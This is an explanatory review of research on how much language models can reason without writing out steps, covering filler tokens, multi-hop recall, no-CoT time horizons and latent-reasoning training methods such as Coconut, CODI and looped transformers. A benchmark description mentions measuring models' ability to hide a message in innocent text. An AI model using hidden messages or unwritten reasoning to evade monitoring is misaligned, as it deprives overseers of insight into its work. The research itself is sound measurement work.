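Several other studies compared the same model with and without written steps, or with more and less reasoning, and found cases where writing out reasoning lowered accuracy. In Wei and colleagues' tests, even large models sometimes did worse with steps. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% and Codex, a related model for code, from 82.3% to 77.9%. The largest LaMDA model fell from 25.5% to 20.6% on algebra questions with five options, but random guessing would get 20%, so the model could barely do these questions even without steps.

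More recent models show a similar pattern on questions where the first answer is often right. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean in social situations, because the model reconsidered an overly literal reading. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and some that depend on the scope of a word, where the model occasionally abandoned a correct answer after further reasoning.

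*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models wrote more when they failed at theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what other people believe or intend. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the failures. This is better evidence that the extra text caused some of them, since hard questions could lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers. According to *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), Stechly and colleagues found that more steps lowered accuracy on planning tasks when the model could not verify its plan.

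Writing out steps can also keep a model from using a better method. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system in which one model coordinates several tools. With thinking turned on, the model sometimes did a calculation in its reasoning and confidently gave a wrong answer. When thinking was turned off, it sent the same problem to the code tool and got it right.

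### Content, length or depth?

When written steps raise accuracy, there are at least three possible reasons. The text may contain useful intermediate results, it may give the model more positions to compute in, or it may lengthen the chain of serial operations. Written steps differ from a direct answer in all three ways, so comparing the two can't separate these effects.

Wei and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length by having the largest LaMDA model write a row of dots before its answer. It got 6.4% on GSM8K, about the same as with no dots, compared with 14.3% with written steps. They also had it write its reasoning after the answer, to see whether the worked examples were enough to bring relevant knowledge to mind, and it got 6.1%. So neither the extra positions nor the examples seem to explain the gain. The dots were a weak test of length, though. There was one for each character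 of the equation that solves the problem, which is much shorter than a written solution, and the model had no training in using them. (Such filler tokens can help models that have learned to use them.)

Sprague and colleagues' experiment with plans is more informative. A plan adds many relevant tokens, yet models that answered straight after writing one missed much of the gain from chain of thought. The gain apparently came from writing out intermediate results. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models needed to write them because a single pass is too shallow to compute them, or because the models weren't trained to compute them in a single pass. Each written result adds both useful content and serial depth, so it is hard to separate their effects here.

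Matching the amount of computation doesn't separate the effect of written text from the effect of added serial depth. Sprague and colleagues suggest that a fair comparison should let the direct method combine answers from several prompts. Voting among 200 one-token answers takes about as many forward passes as writing a 200-token chain, but each answer still comes from a single pass. Looped layers allow a cleaner comparison because they add serial depth without text, but they usually require training a different model.

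## How much can language models work out without writing anything?

The most direct way to measure hidden computation is to test an ordinary model's no-CoT performance, which is its accuracy when it must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Leading models of late 2025 and early 2026 could do tasks this way that take people roughly three minutes.

### Keeping a model from writing

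Many current models write out steps even when the prompt forbids it. To prevent this, Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to reply with only a number and showed them ten solved examples in that format. For Claude models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:", a technique called prefilling, so the next token had to be part of the answer.

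Results are less reliable for models whose developers don't allow prefilling. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic expressions and four-digit multiplication. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to count before answering, it wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies. They discarded those replies, but a model probably skips written reasoning mostly on easy problems, so the remaining replies overstate its accuracy.

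Results from Opus 4.5, which does accept prefilling, give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Without prefilling, it reasoned in 61% of its replies and scored 67.4% on those where it didn't. With prefilling, it almost never reasoned and scored 57.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on the same arithmetic problems, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.2, but neither model accepts prefilling, so that jump is somewhat uncertain.

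### From accuracy to human minutes

An accuracy of 45% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the problems are. Researchers therefore convert accuracy into a 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. They record or estimate how long each problem takes people, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log₂ t))).

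Here t is the human time in minutes, and the fit determines a and b. The probability is one half where b log₂ t = a. For example, suppose a model solves 80% of one-minute problems and 20% of 16-minute problems. Those lengths are four doublings apart and the curve is symmetric, so the horizon is two doublings from each, at four minutes of human time, though the model answers in seconds.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (Greenblatt, 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems answered without chain of thought, and the horizon has doubled about every nine months. The 907 fairly easy competition problems come mostly from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle school contest, and from Hungarian high school contests. Opus 4.5 correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but gave the wrong number of three-digit palindromes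 that are multiples of 11 (the answer is 8). Each problem would take a person an estimated three to four minutes.

Those times are Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a typical participant in the AIME, a selective American high school contest, would need. If every estimate were twice the true time, the actual horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with difficulty would distort both figures.

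### A test on 43 benchmarks

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) extended this work well beyond mathematics in *Think Fast: Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use, and safety-related abilities such as hiding a message in innocent text. The main results use only tasks with short answers, because a model that writes a long program can reason in its comments.

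The human times are for a person with a calculator, pencil and paper, but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest.

They also measured difficulty in tokens instead of human time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, tried each question eight times with written reasoning, and the researchers counted the tokens in its shortest successful attempt, dropping questions it never solved. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the whole calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and answers.

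| Measure of difficulty | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Doubling time (95% interval) | Projected for 2028 | Projected for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | About 3 minutes | 373 days (167–691) | 7 minutes | 25 minutes |
| o3-mini's tokens | About 1,500 | 437 days (341–571) | 3,700 | 12,000 |

GPT-5.5's horizon is no longer than the one Greenblatt found for the older Opus 4.5, but the two studies used different problems and compared the models with different people, so this doesn't show that progress stopped.

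Within single domains, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days, so the growth doesn't come from one kind of question. The rate of growth is much less certain. Using only questions with measured human times gives a similar doubling time of 349 days, but with an interval of 166 to 1,883 days. The projections for 2030 are also hard to check with these tests, because only one of the short-answer benchmarks has tasks that take people more than half an hour.

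Ward and colleagues compare their trend with one for agentic software tasks, on which models write out their reasoning and use tools. They report that the horizon on those tasks doubles every 182 days, compared with 373 days in their own trend. Over two years, the first grows 16-fold and the second about fourfold. The two trends were similar until GPT-4, released in 2023, and then separated. Ward and colleagues conclude that most progress since then has come from written reasoning.

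This is plausible, but the comparison is rough. The interval for the slower trend includes 182 days. The software trend comes from the evaluation group METR, which gives a doubling time of about seven months, or some 210 days, for its original tasks (METR, 2026). METR adds that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The two trends also use different tasks, so part of the difference between them may have nothing to do with writing. Running all 14 models on the same questions with and without written reasoning would be more informative.

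### Recall or reasoning?

A model that has memorised the answer to a hard question can give it without reasoning. Such recall would raise the measured horizon, and because newer models tend to have memorised more, it could also make the horizon seem to grow faster. Counting o3-mini's tokens doesn't correct for this, since a model that recalls an answer still gets credit for all the tokens o3-mini needed.

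Ward and colleagues accept that some of their benchmarks test factual recall, but they argue that many others require a lot of reasoning, so the horizon tracks reasoning "well, but imperfectly". This defence is fairly weak. The similar trends across domains support it somewhat, but models could have memorised answers in every domain.

Greenblatt checked whether accuracy fell on harder problems, as it should if a model works out the answers. On several well-known sets of competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without writing anything and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones, so Greenblatt rejected those sets as contaminated. On the 907 problems in the new set, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Most of these problems probably still occur somewhere in the training text, though usually not next to their answers.

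The horizons may also be too low. Models trained to reason at length rarely have to answer immediately, and they might perform better with a different prompt. Ward and colleagues therefore describe their result as a lower bound.

### Dots, counting and repeated questions

Filler tokens give a model more room for hidden computation without letting it write anything useful. They didn't help in early tests, such as the one in which Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA a row of dots. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced a model's written reasoning with "..." tokens, up to the length of its longest chain of thought for the question, and this didn't help either.

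*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can learn to use filler dots in place of written reasoning. On certain tasks, small models did as well with dots as with a chain of thought, but they needed special training on examples of written reasoning that split the task into parts a model can do in parallel. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which had no such training, gained nothing from filler on common tests.

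Later models do gain from it. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 100 or 1 to 300 after the problem, or repeated the problem several times, before the models answered. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Problem once | With filler | Problem repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition problems | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
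| Gemini 2.5 Pro, arithmetic | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, arithmetic | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

Claude Opus 3, from 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable gain. Repeats seem to lengthen the time horizon of models that can use them by a fairly constant factor of about 1.3. Very long filler often lowers accuracy again.

Greenblatt's tests on Opus 4.5 suggest that the filler itself improved accuracy, rather than the instructions telling the model that filler would give it extra space to process the problem. Accuracy stayed at 45.8% when Greenblatt promised filler but didn't supply it, and calling the numbers "distractor tokens" didn't reduce the gain. Rows of dots and Latin placeholder text worked about as well as counting.

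Baherwani and colleagues found similar gains for Opus 4.5, from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Filler placed before the question made little difference, which makes sense because the mask prevents those positions from using information from the question. The mask may also explain why repeating a problem helps. Early words in the first copy can't draw on later ones, but every position in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy.

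The effect of filler varies widely between models and tasks. Filler barely helped DeepSeek-V3 on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, but in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), it raised the same model's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Some fillers lower accuracy: after a list of animals, one Qwen model's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to zero because it stopped giving short answers in the required format.

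### More width, the same depth

Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because the dots don't carry results back to the bottom layer. Pfau and colleagues therefore don't expect filler to let transformers solve problems outside TC0, although written steps can.

The extra positions are most useful when a task splits into independent pieces. For example, a model deciding whether any three numbers in a list of 20 add up to zero can check many of the 1,140 possible combinations in parallel, because no check depends on another.

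Greenblatt's arithmetic problems don't split up so easily. One of them is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means division rounded down. It has six operations, and five of them form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before. Filler can still help with such a problem if the chain fits within the model's layers. Extra positions can compute the digit products of a multiplication side by side, or shorten the chain itself, as combining swaps in pairs does in the cup game. Greenblatt likewise argues that filler can help with very serial problems even though it doesn't remove the limit that the number of layers imposes.

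Brauer and colleagues examined DeepSeek-V3's hidden states to see where this work happens. In a simplified version of their task, x = 51, y = 2x − 21, and the model has to find 3y − 79. The calculation goes through 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. They translated the hidden states at each layer into the tokens they most resembled, and averaged the results over 500 problems of this kind. Without filler, the values appeared one after another in successively higher layers at the position of the answer. With 25 dots as filler, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So on this task, filler seems to work like an ordinary single pass with more room, rather than a silent chain of thought.

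But this doesn't explain every gain. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples, and counting filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. Without access to the question, those positions can't have computed any part of the answer, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention.

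### Chaining facts

To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can look up element 86, which is radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question. It needs very little calculation, but the second lookup depends on the first.

Models can sometimes answer such questions correctly without making both hops. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because many texts mention both her and that country. The researchers therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

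Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out shortcuts by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models combined two invented facts well when they wrote out their reasoning but failed when they didn't. They could succeed without written reasoning when one of the facts was real and they already knew it.

Models may fail in such cases because they finish the first hop too late. According to Brauer and colleagues, Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that models identify the linking item (here, the number 86) in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. Copying a hidden state from a late layer back into an early one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Writing a token has a similar effect, since it feeds the result of the first hop back into the first layer.

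By the end of 2025, some models could chain real facts fairly well. The questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) link atomic numbers, ages at death, prize winners, US states and similar facts. They have so many possible answers that guessing the most common one is right less than 5% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the filler text is the numbers 1 to 300.

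| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, and every model was at or near chance on four. The Gemini results are less certain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, and estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that undetected reasoning greatly inflated the scores.

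The models can recall the individual facts. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, so chaining them without loss would give it over 99% on the two-hop questions, but it did worse on those than Opus 4. The number of steps doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. When Greenblatt put tables with all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. The difficulty seems to be recalling one fact from the weights and then using it to recall another within the same pass.

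Another of Greenblatt's tests supports this. With repeats, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death. The model can recall both facts in parallel and then add them. It was right only 7.3% of the time when it had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which requires one more lookup at the end. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% on the first task to 36% on the second.

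In one informal test, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra could answer questions with four or five hops, some involving fairly rare facts, while the company's earlier Sol model managed two or three. The tester suspects that Astra's reported looping helps, because each loop gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers.

### The gap within one model

Opus 4.5 did much better with written reasoning than with hidden computation alone. On Greenblatt's competition problems, it got 45% right when it answered immediately, 51% with filler or repeats of the problem, and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. On the questions about chained facts, it got 96.8% right with written reasoning. It got at least 95% at every number of hops, including the four-hop questions, which no model in that study could do without writing.

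These scores understate the gap because the scores with written reasoning are already close to the maximum. Time horizons can show a larger difference. With written reasoning and tools, Opus 4.5's estimated horizon on software tasks was 4 hours and 49 minutes, over 80 times its 3.5 minutes on mathematics without writing. The tasks are very different and the software estimate is imprecise, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, 1 hour and 49 minutes, is about 30 times the mathematics horizon.

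Newer models can nevertheless work out some things without writing that older ones had to write down. When it answers immediately, GPT-5.5 has about an even chance of solving a question for which o3-mini needed at least 1,500 tokens of reasoning. Many of those tokens were probably repetition, checking or ordinary grammar, so this doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 performs 1,500 steps in its hidden states. Written reasoning also seems to have improved faster than reasoning without writing. If Ward and colleagues' two trends continued, the ratio of the horizon with writing to the horizon without it would double about once a year, though looped models such as Astra could reduce it.

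## Do models trained to reason in hidden states beat models that write?

Most language models have had little training in reasoning without text. Several groups have therefore trained models to reason in hidden states and compared them with models of the same size that write out their reasoning. On school math problems, the best hidden-state models with up to three billion parameters score within about a point of the models that write, and they answer faster. But they learn from written solutions, and the chains of thought they replace are short.

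### Taking the written steps away

Stepwise internalisation starts with a model that writes out its steps, then trains it to work without them by removing a few tokens at a time. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to write out long multiplication. For 12 × 34, the model writes 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number in reverse order. The researchers then deleted tokens from the start of the chain, trained the model on what remained, and repeated this until the model gave the answer without writing any steps.

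Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which can make training unstable. Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer after every deletion because it adjusts each weight update using a record of earlier ones. They also deleted a few extra tokens in about 2% of cases to give the model practice at the next stage. Leaving out either measure lowered accuracy on seven-digit numbers, and so did deleting from the end of the chain.

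To multiply two nine-digit numbers, the model originally wrote 246 tokens of working. After internalisation it wrote none and got 99% of the products right, about 11 times as fast. With written steps it got 100% right, and a model trained only on answers got none right. Reversing the digits makes the task easier, because the carries then run in the same direction as the output and each pass has to finish only one column. With 11-digit numbers the model couldn't internalise the whole chain, but when it still wrote part of it, it got over 70% right and was four times as fast as when it wrote the whole chain.

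Bai and colleagues' analysis of four-digit multiplication helps explain why training on answers alone fails. Their small model got about 81% of individual digits right but never learned the four middle ones, even though these were soon its only source of error. The researchers describe this as a local optimum, a point from which no small change to the weights helps much.

The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on four products of digits in its own column and on the carry from six earlier products. A model that leaves out one of the four will usually get the digit wrong, so it probably gains little from learning the products one by one. Written steps make each product a separate training target.

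*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead blames the format, arguing that writing numbers as a line of digits separates values that are needed together. If the digit products are in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring values, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. That is a fair point about multiplication, but someone has to design such a grid for every new task. Stepwise internalisation needs only written solutions, so Deng and colleagues could also try it on GSM8K, the set of school math problems, where it did worse than writing at every model size. Mistral 7B got 51% right with internalisation, compared with 68% when it wrote out its reasoning and 38% when it had trained only on answers. With Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, internalisation added 3 points to the 28% from answer-only training,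 while writing reached 74%.

### Coconut: replacing steps with continuous thoughts

Coconut removes written steps in the same gradual way but puts continuous thoughts in their place. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, give an example from GSM8K in which a man cuts his grass whenever it has grown from 2 to 4 inches. It grows half an inch a month, each cut costs $100, and the question is what he pays per year. The written solution has four steps:

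4 − 2 = 2

2 / 0.5 = 4

12 / 4 = 3

100 × 3 = 300

The model first learns to write all four lines. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first line, and the model writes the other three. Four thoughts then replace two lines, and six replace three. In the last stage, the fourth line is removed too, leaving the model with six thoughts for the whole problem. The model is trained only to predict the text after the thoughts, so a thought doesn't have to reproduce the line it replaced, as long as it helps predict what follows.

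Hao and colleagues also made a logic test called ProsQA. Each problem lists rules about invented categories, such as "every terpus is a brimpus", and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The rules form a graph with an average of 23 points and 36 connections, and the model has to find a path through it. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-2 after different kinds of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
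|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with blank tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Continuous thoughts without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |

On GSM8K, the model that wrote out its reasoning scored almost nine points higher than Coconut. Coconut's hidden thoughts still helped, since a version with blank tokens in their place scored ten points lower. On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than the model that wrote. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a parallel search, in which a thought keeps several paths open while a written chain commits to one. But a version trained through the same stages without thoughts did nearly as well as Coconut. So most of the gain on ProsQA came from the training schedule, which taught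 GPT-2 to solve these puzzles in an ordinary forward pass. Hao and colleagues suggest that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on this test.

Coconut also helped larger models less. It raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's GSM8K score from 26.0% with answer-only training to 31.7%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues didn't report how these two models scored with written reasoning. They suspect that larger models have had so much training on language that switching to vectors is harder.

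### CODI: matching one hidden state

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model on both kinds of reasoning at once, without stages. The model solves each problem twice, first with the written steps in view and then with six continuous thoughts. Both versions end with "The answer is:". In the first version, attention has collected the results of the written steps in the hidden states at the colon. Training therefore pushes the second version's hidden states at the colon towards those of the first, in every layer.

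The written version has to leave out its last step, which contains the answer. If that step is kept, accuracy falls from 43.7% to 31.7%, because the state at the colon could copy the answer and would hold little about the reasoning. Without the matching signal, accuracy falls to 24.5%, not far above the 19.1% from answer-only training.

With GPT-2, CODI was the first continuous-thought method to roughly match written steps on GSM8K, scoring 43.7% against 44.1% in about a third of the time. But with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored six points lower than written steps.

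The ranking changes on logic puzzles. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested CODI and Coconut on ProsQA. With GPT-2, Coconut scored 97.8%, while CODI scored 80.8%, about the same as written reasoning. This fits the view that Coconut's training stages matter more on ProsQA than its hidden-state thoughts, because CODI has similar thoughts but no stages. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, both methods scored at least 99%, compared with 90.6% for written reasoning.

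### Closing the gap with loops

Continuous thoughts fall further behind written reasoning as models grow, at least on GSM8K. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, nearly closed this gap at 3 billion parameters with a method called LOTUS. It places 150 blank positions, in six blocks of 25, between the question and the answer, and runs the whole model over them in six passes. Each block corresponds to one step of the written solution. The model is trained to predict the matching token of that step at every position after the sixth pass, and to produce the answer from the hidden states. In use, the model writes only the answer.

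The table compares the methods on GSM8K. Each row has its own baselines, because the groups trained their models in slightly different ways.

| Base model | Method | Answers only | Hidden steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Stepwise internalisation | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 16.5 | 34.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 19.1 | 43.7 | 44.1 |
| GPT-2 | LOTUS | 19.1 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
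| Llama, 1 billion | CODI | 30.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Llama, 1 billion | LOTUS | 28.8 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | CODI | 38.3 | 60.8 | 71.5 |
| Llama, 3 billion | LOTUS | 38.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Stepwise internalisation | 38 | 51 | 68 |

Adding CODI's matching signal brought LOTUS to 70.6% at 3 billion parameters. On three other sets of math problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for written reasoning. Most of that lead came from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. LOTUS did slightly worse than written reasoning on GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers.

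LOTUS took 133 milliseconds per problem to reason, while writing took 339. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare formulas, LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and writing took 964. Accuracy in that comparison was about equal, at 68%.

LOTUS takes less time than writing out the reasoning, but it does more computation. Its six loops over 150 positions make about 900 position updates. Shen and colleagues count about 25 tokens in an average solution written in formulas and 69 in one written in sentences, so LOTUS does about 36 times as many updates as the first and 13 times as many as the second. It is faster because it needs only six passes in sequence, instead of 25 or more. Fan and colleagues timed one problem at a time, so the advantage could be smaller on a chip that serves many users at once.

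### Looped language models that also write

LOTUS adds loops to an already trained model for one kind of problem. Other groups train looped models on general text from the start. Geiping and colleagues released Huginn in 2025, and Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues released the Ouro models later that year. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, an Apple study by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes how the two designs differ. Huginn passes the text through some ordinary layers, repeats a block in the middle, and ends with more ordinary layers. Each loop also receives the output of the first layers, and the number of loops varied at random during training. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers, and during training it predicted the next token after each loop.

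More loops don't always help much. Huginn solved 23.2% of the programming problems in HumanEval with 32 loops and 20.1% with 16. Its scores on multiple-choice tests were nearly the same at both settings.

The Apple researchers got more out of the loops by comparing the first with the last. Their method changes the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens:

z′ = z_R + ω(z_R − z₁),

where z₁ is the score after the first loop, z_R the score after the last, and ω the strength of the change. Suppose "7" leads "8" by one point after the first loop and by two after the last. With ω = 0.5, the lead becomes 2.5. On competition problems from AIME 2024, this raised Ouro-2.6B-Thinking from 61.9% to 73.3% without further training. The loops seem to have moved the scores in a useful direction, but not far enough. With the same correction, models could run half their loops and match their usual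 average on multiple-choice tests, which saved between 22.5% and 48.2% of the computation.

The Thinking version of Ouro writes out its reasoning and loops for every token of it, so these AIME scores don't show that hidden reasoning can replace text. The looped model in *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) also writes out its reasoning. It produced 715,596 tokens for 7,473 GSM8K problems, or about 96 per problem, with four passes per token. The later passes mostly reordered tokens that were already near the top after the first pass, and rarely promoted an unlikely one. In this model, looping looks more like a way to choose each written token carefully than a substitute for written reasoning.

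A looped model that writes should therefore be compared with an ordinary model that also writes and uses as much computation. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Closing the Loop*, training looped and ordinary models on the same data. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters matched the looped model in size, and one with 3.9 billion roughly matched its computation at three loops. At equal computation, the looped model generated text as fast as the ordinary one, with fewer weights to store.

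Looping saves memory on weights, but usually not on stored states. As *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) explains, each loop normally reads the states that the same loop produced at earlier positions. The model therefore has to keep a separate set of states for every loop, which on a long text can use up much of the memory saved on weights. Some newer models learn to share one set between loops.

### When later loops undo a correct answer

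Extra loops can also lower accuracy. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, call this "latent overthinking". They studied TRM, a network with 7 million parameters that solves puzzles and doesn't process language, on very hard Sudokus. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers of computation and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. In the second half of that run, the network put a wrong digit at least once in 20.9% of the cells it had previously got right. Almost a fifth of the puzzles it had solved became incorrect again within 36 further updates.

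The cause, according to Li and colleagues, is that each loop passes on only its newest state. If a loop damages a correct result, later loops have no other copy to go back to. Their repair, InfiLoop, treats the output of a loop as a proposal and moves only part of the way towards it:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − hₜ₋₁).

Here h is the state the network carries forward, z is the proposal, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The network computes γ by comparing a learned score for the proposal with the total score of earlier proposals, which count for less over time. While the network was searching, γ averaged about 0.40. In the update that completed a puzzle, it jumped to 0.91, so the solution replaced most of the old state. Afterwards it settled at 0.56, but by then the proposals hardly differed from the state, so the updates changed little. InfiLoop lost none of its solved puzzles in the same test.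 It reached 90.9% at 1,872 layers and 92.7% at 24,960 layers, and Li and colleagues report 97.9% for the complete system.

The decline can be avoided even without the repair. When Li and colleagues retrained TRM with its original recipe, it scored 83.7% at 24,960 layers, compared with 73.6% in its standard setting. So a looped network's training may matter as much as the connections between its loops.

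The Sudoku scores are also weak evidence about whether hidden reasoning beats written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini all scored 0% on these puzzles, but they are general models from early 2025, while InfiLoop trained on 1,000 Sudokus in about 1,000 variants each. A fairer comparison would be with a network of the same size trained on the same puzzles to write out Sudoku steps.

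Looped language models show a milder form of the problem. *Think-at-Hard* (2026) checked the next-token predictions of a version of Ouro that always ran two loops. The predictions after each loop were both right for 71.0% of tokens and both wrong for 18.2%. For the remaining 10.8%, only one was right, so the second loop corrected some predictions and spoiled others. Changes between loops can also be useful, as in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), where a looped model dropped a leading answer in 32% of cases, mostly in favour of the correct one.

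### How much do hidden reasoners owe to written steps?

All the methods that did well on GSM8K learned from written solutions. GPT-4 generated most of the 385,000 training problems and their steps, so a larger model had already done much of the reasoning in writing.

Coconut depends completely on written steps in its training. Without the stages that start from them, it did no better than answer-only training. LOTUS depends on them less. When Fan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on the answers, it still got 63.3% of GSM8K right, compared with 38.3% without loops. Training it to predict the written steps as well added about seven points. The models with and without loops had both already learned from a lot of written text, so that alone doesn't explain the gap between them.

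Cui and colleagues compared four methods by how closely written steps guide them. In Coconut and CODI, the guidance is weak because it reaches the hidden-state thoughts only through later text or through the state before the answer. In *SIM-CoT* (2025), each thought must contain enough information for a decoder to reconstruct the matching written step. CoLaR trains each thought to match the average of the vectors of several consecutive written tokens.

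Cui and colleagues tested whether the models' answers depended on their reasoning by adding enough random noise to destroy it just before the model answered. For the model that writes its reasoning, they added the noise to the last token of that reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama.

| Method | Guidance | GSM8K | GSM8K with noise | ProsQA | ProsQA with noise |
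|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | Weak | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Written steps | – | 61.7 | 0.03 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

On ProsQA, three of the four hidden methods did about as well without their thoughts, so their high scores aren't evidence of reasoning in several hidden steps. On GSM8K, the thoughts clearly mattered. Without them, CODI scored 27.5%, close to the 30.9% that Shen and colleagues got from the same base model with answer-only training. Cui and colleagues regard the remaining accuracy as a sign of shortcuts, but the model may have fallen back on what it can work out in a single pass. CODI's thoughts would then account for the other 28 points.

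The row for written steps is a poor comparison. ProsQA offers two options, so a model that ignored its reasoning and guessed would get about 50%. The score of 0.4% suggests that the noise stopped the model from giving usable answers.

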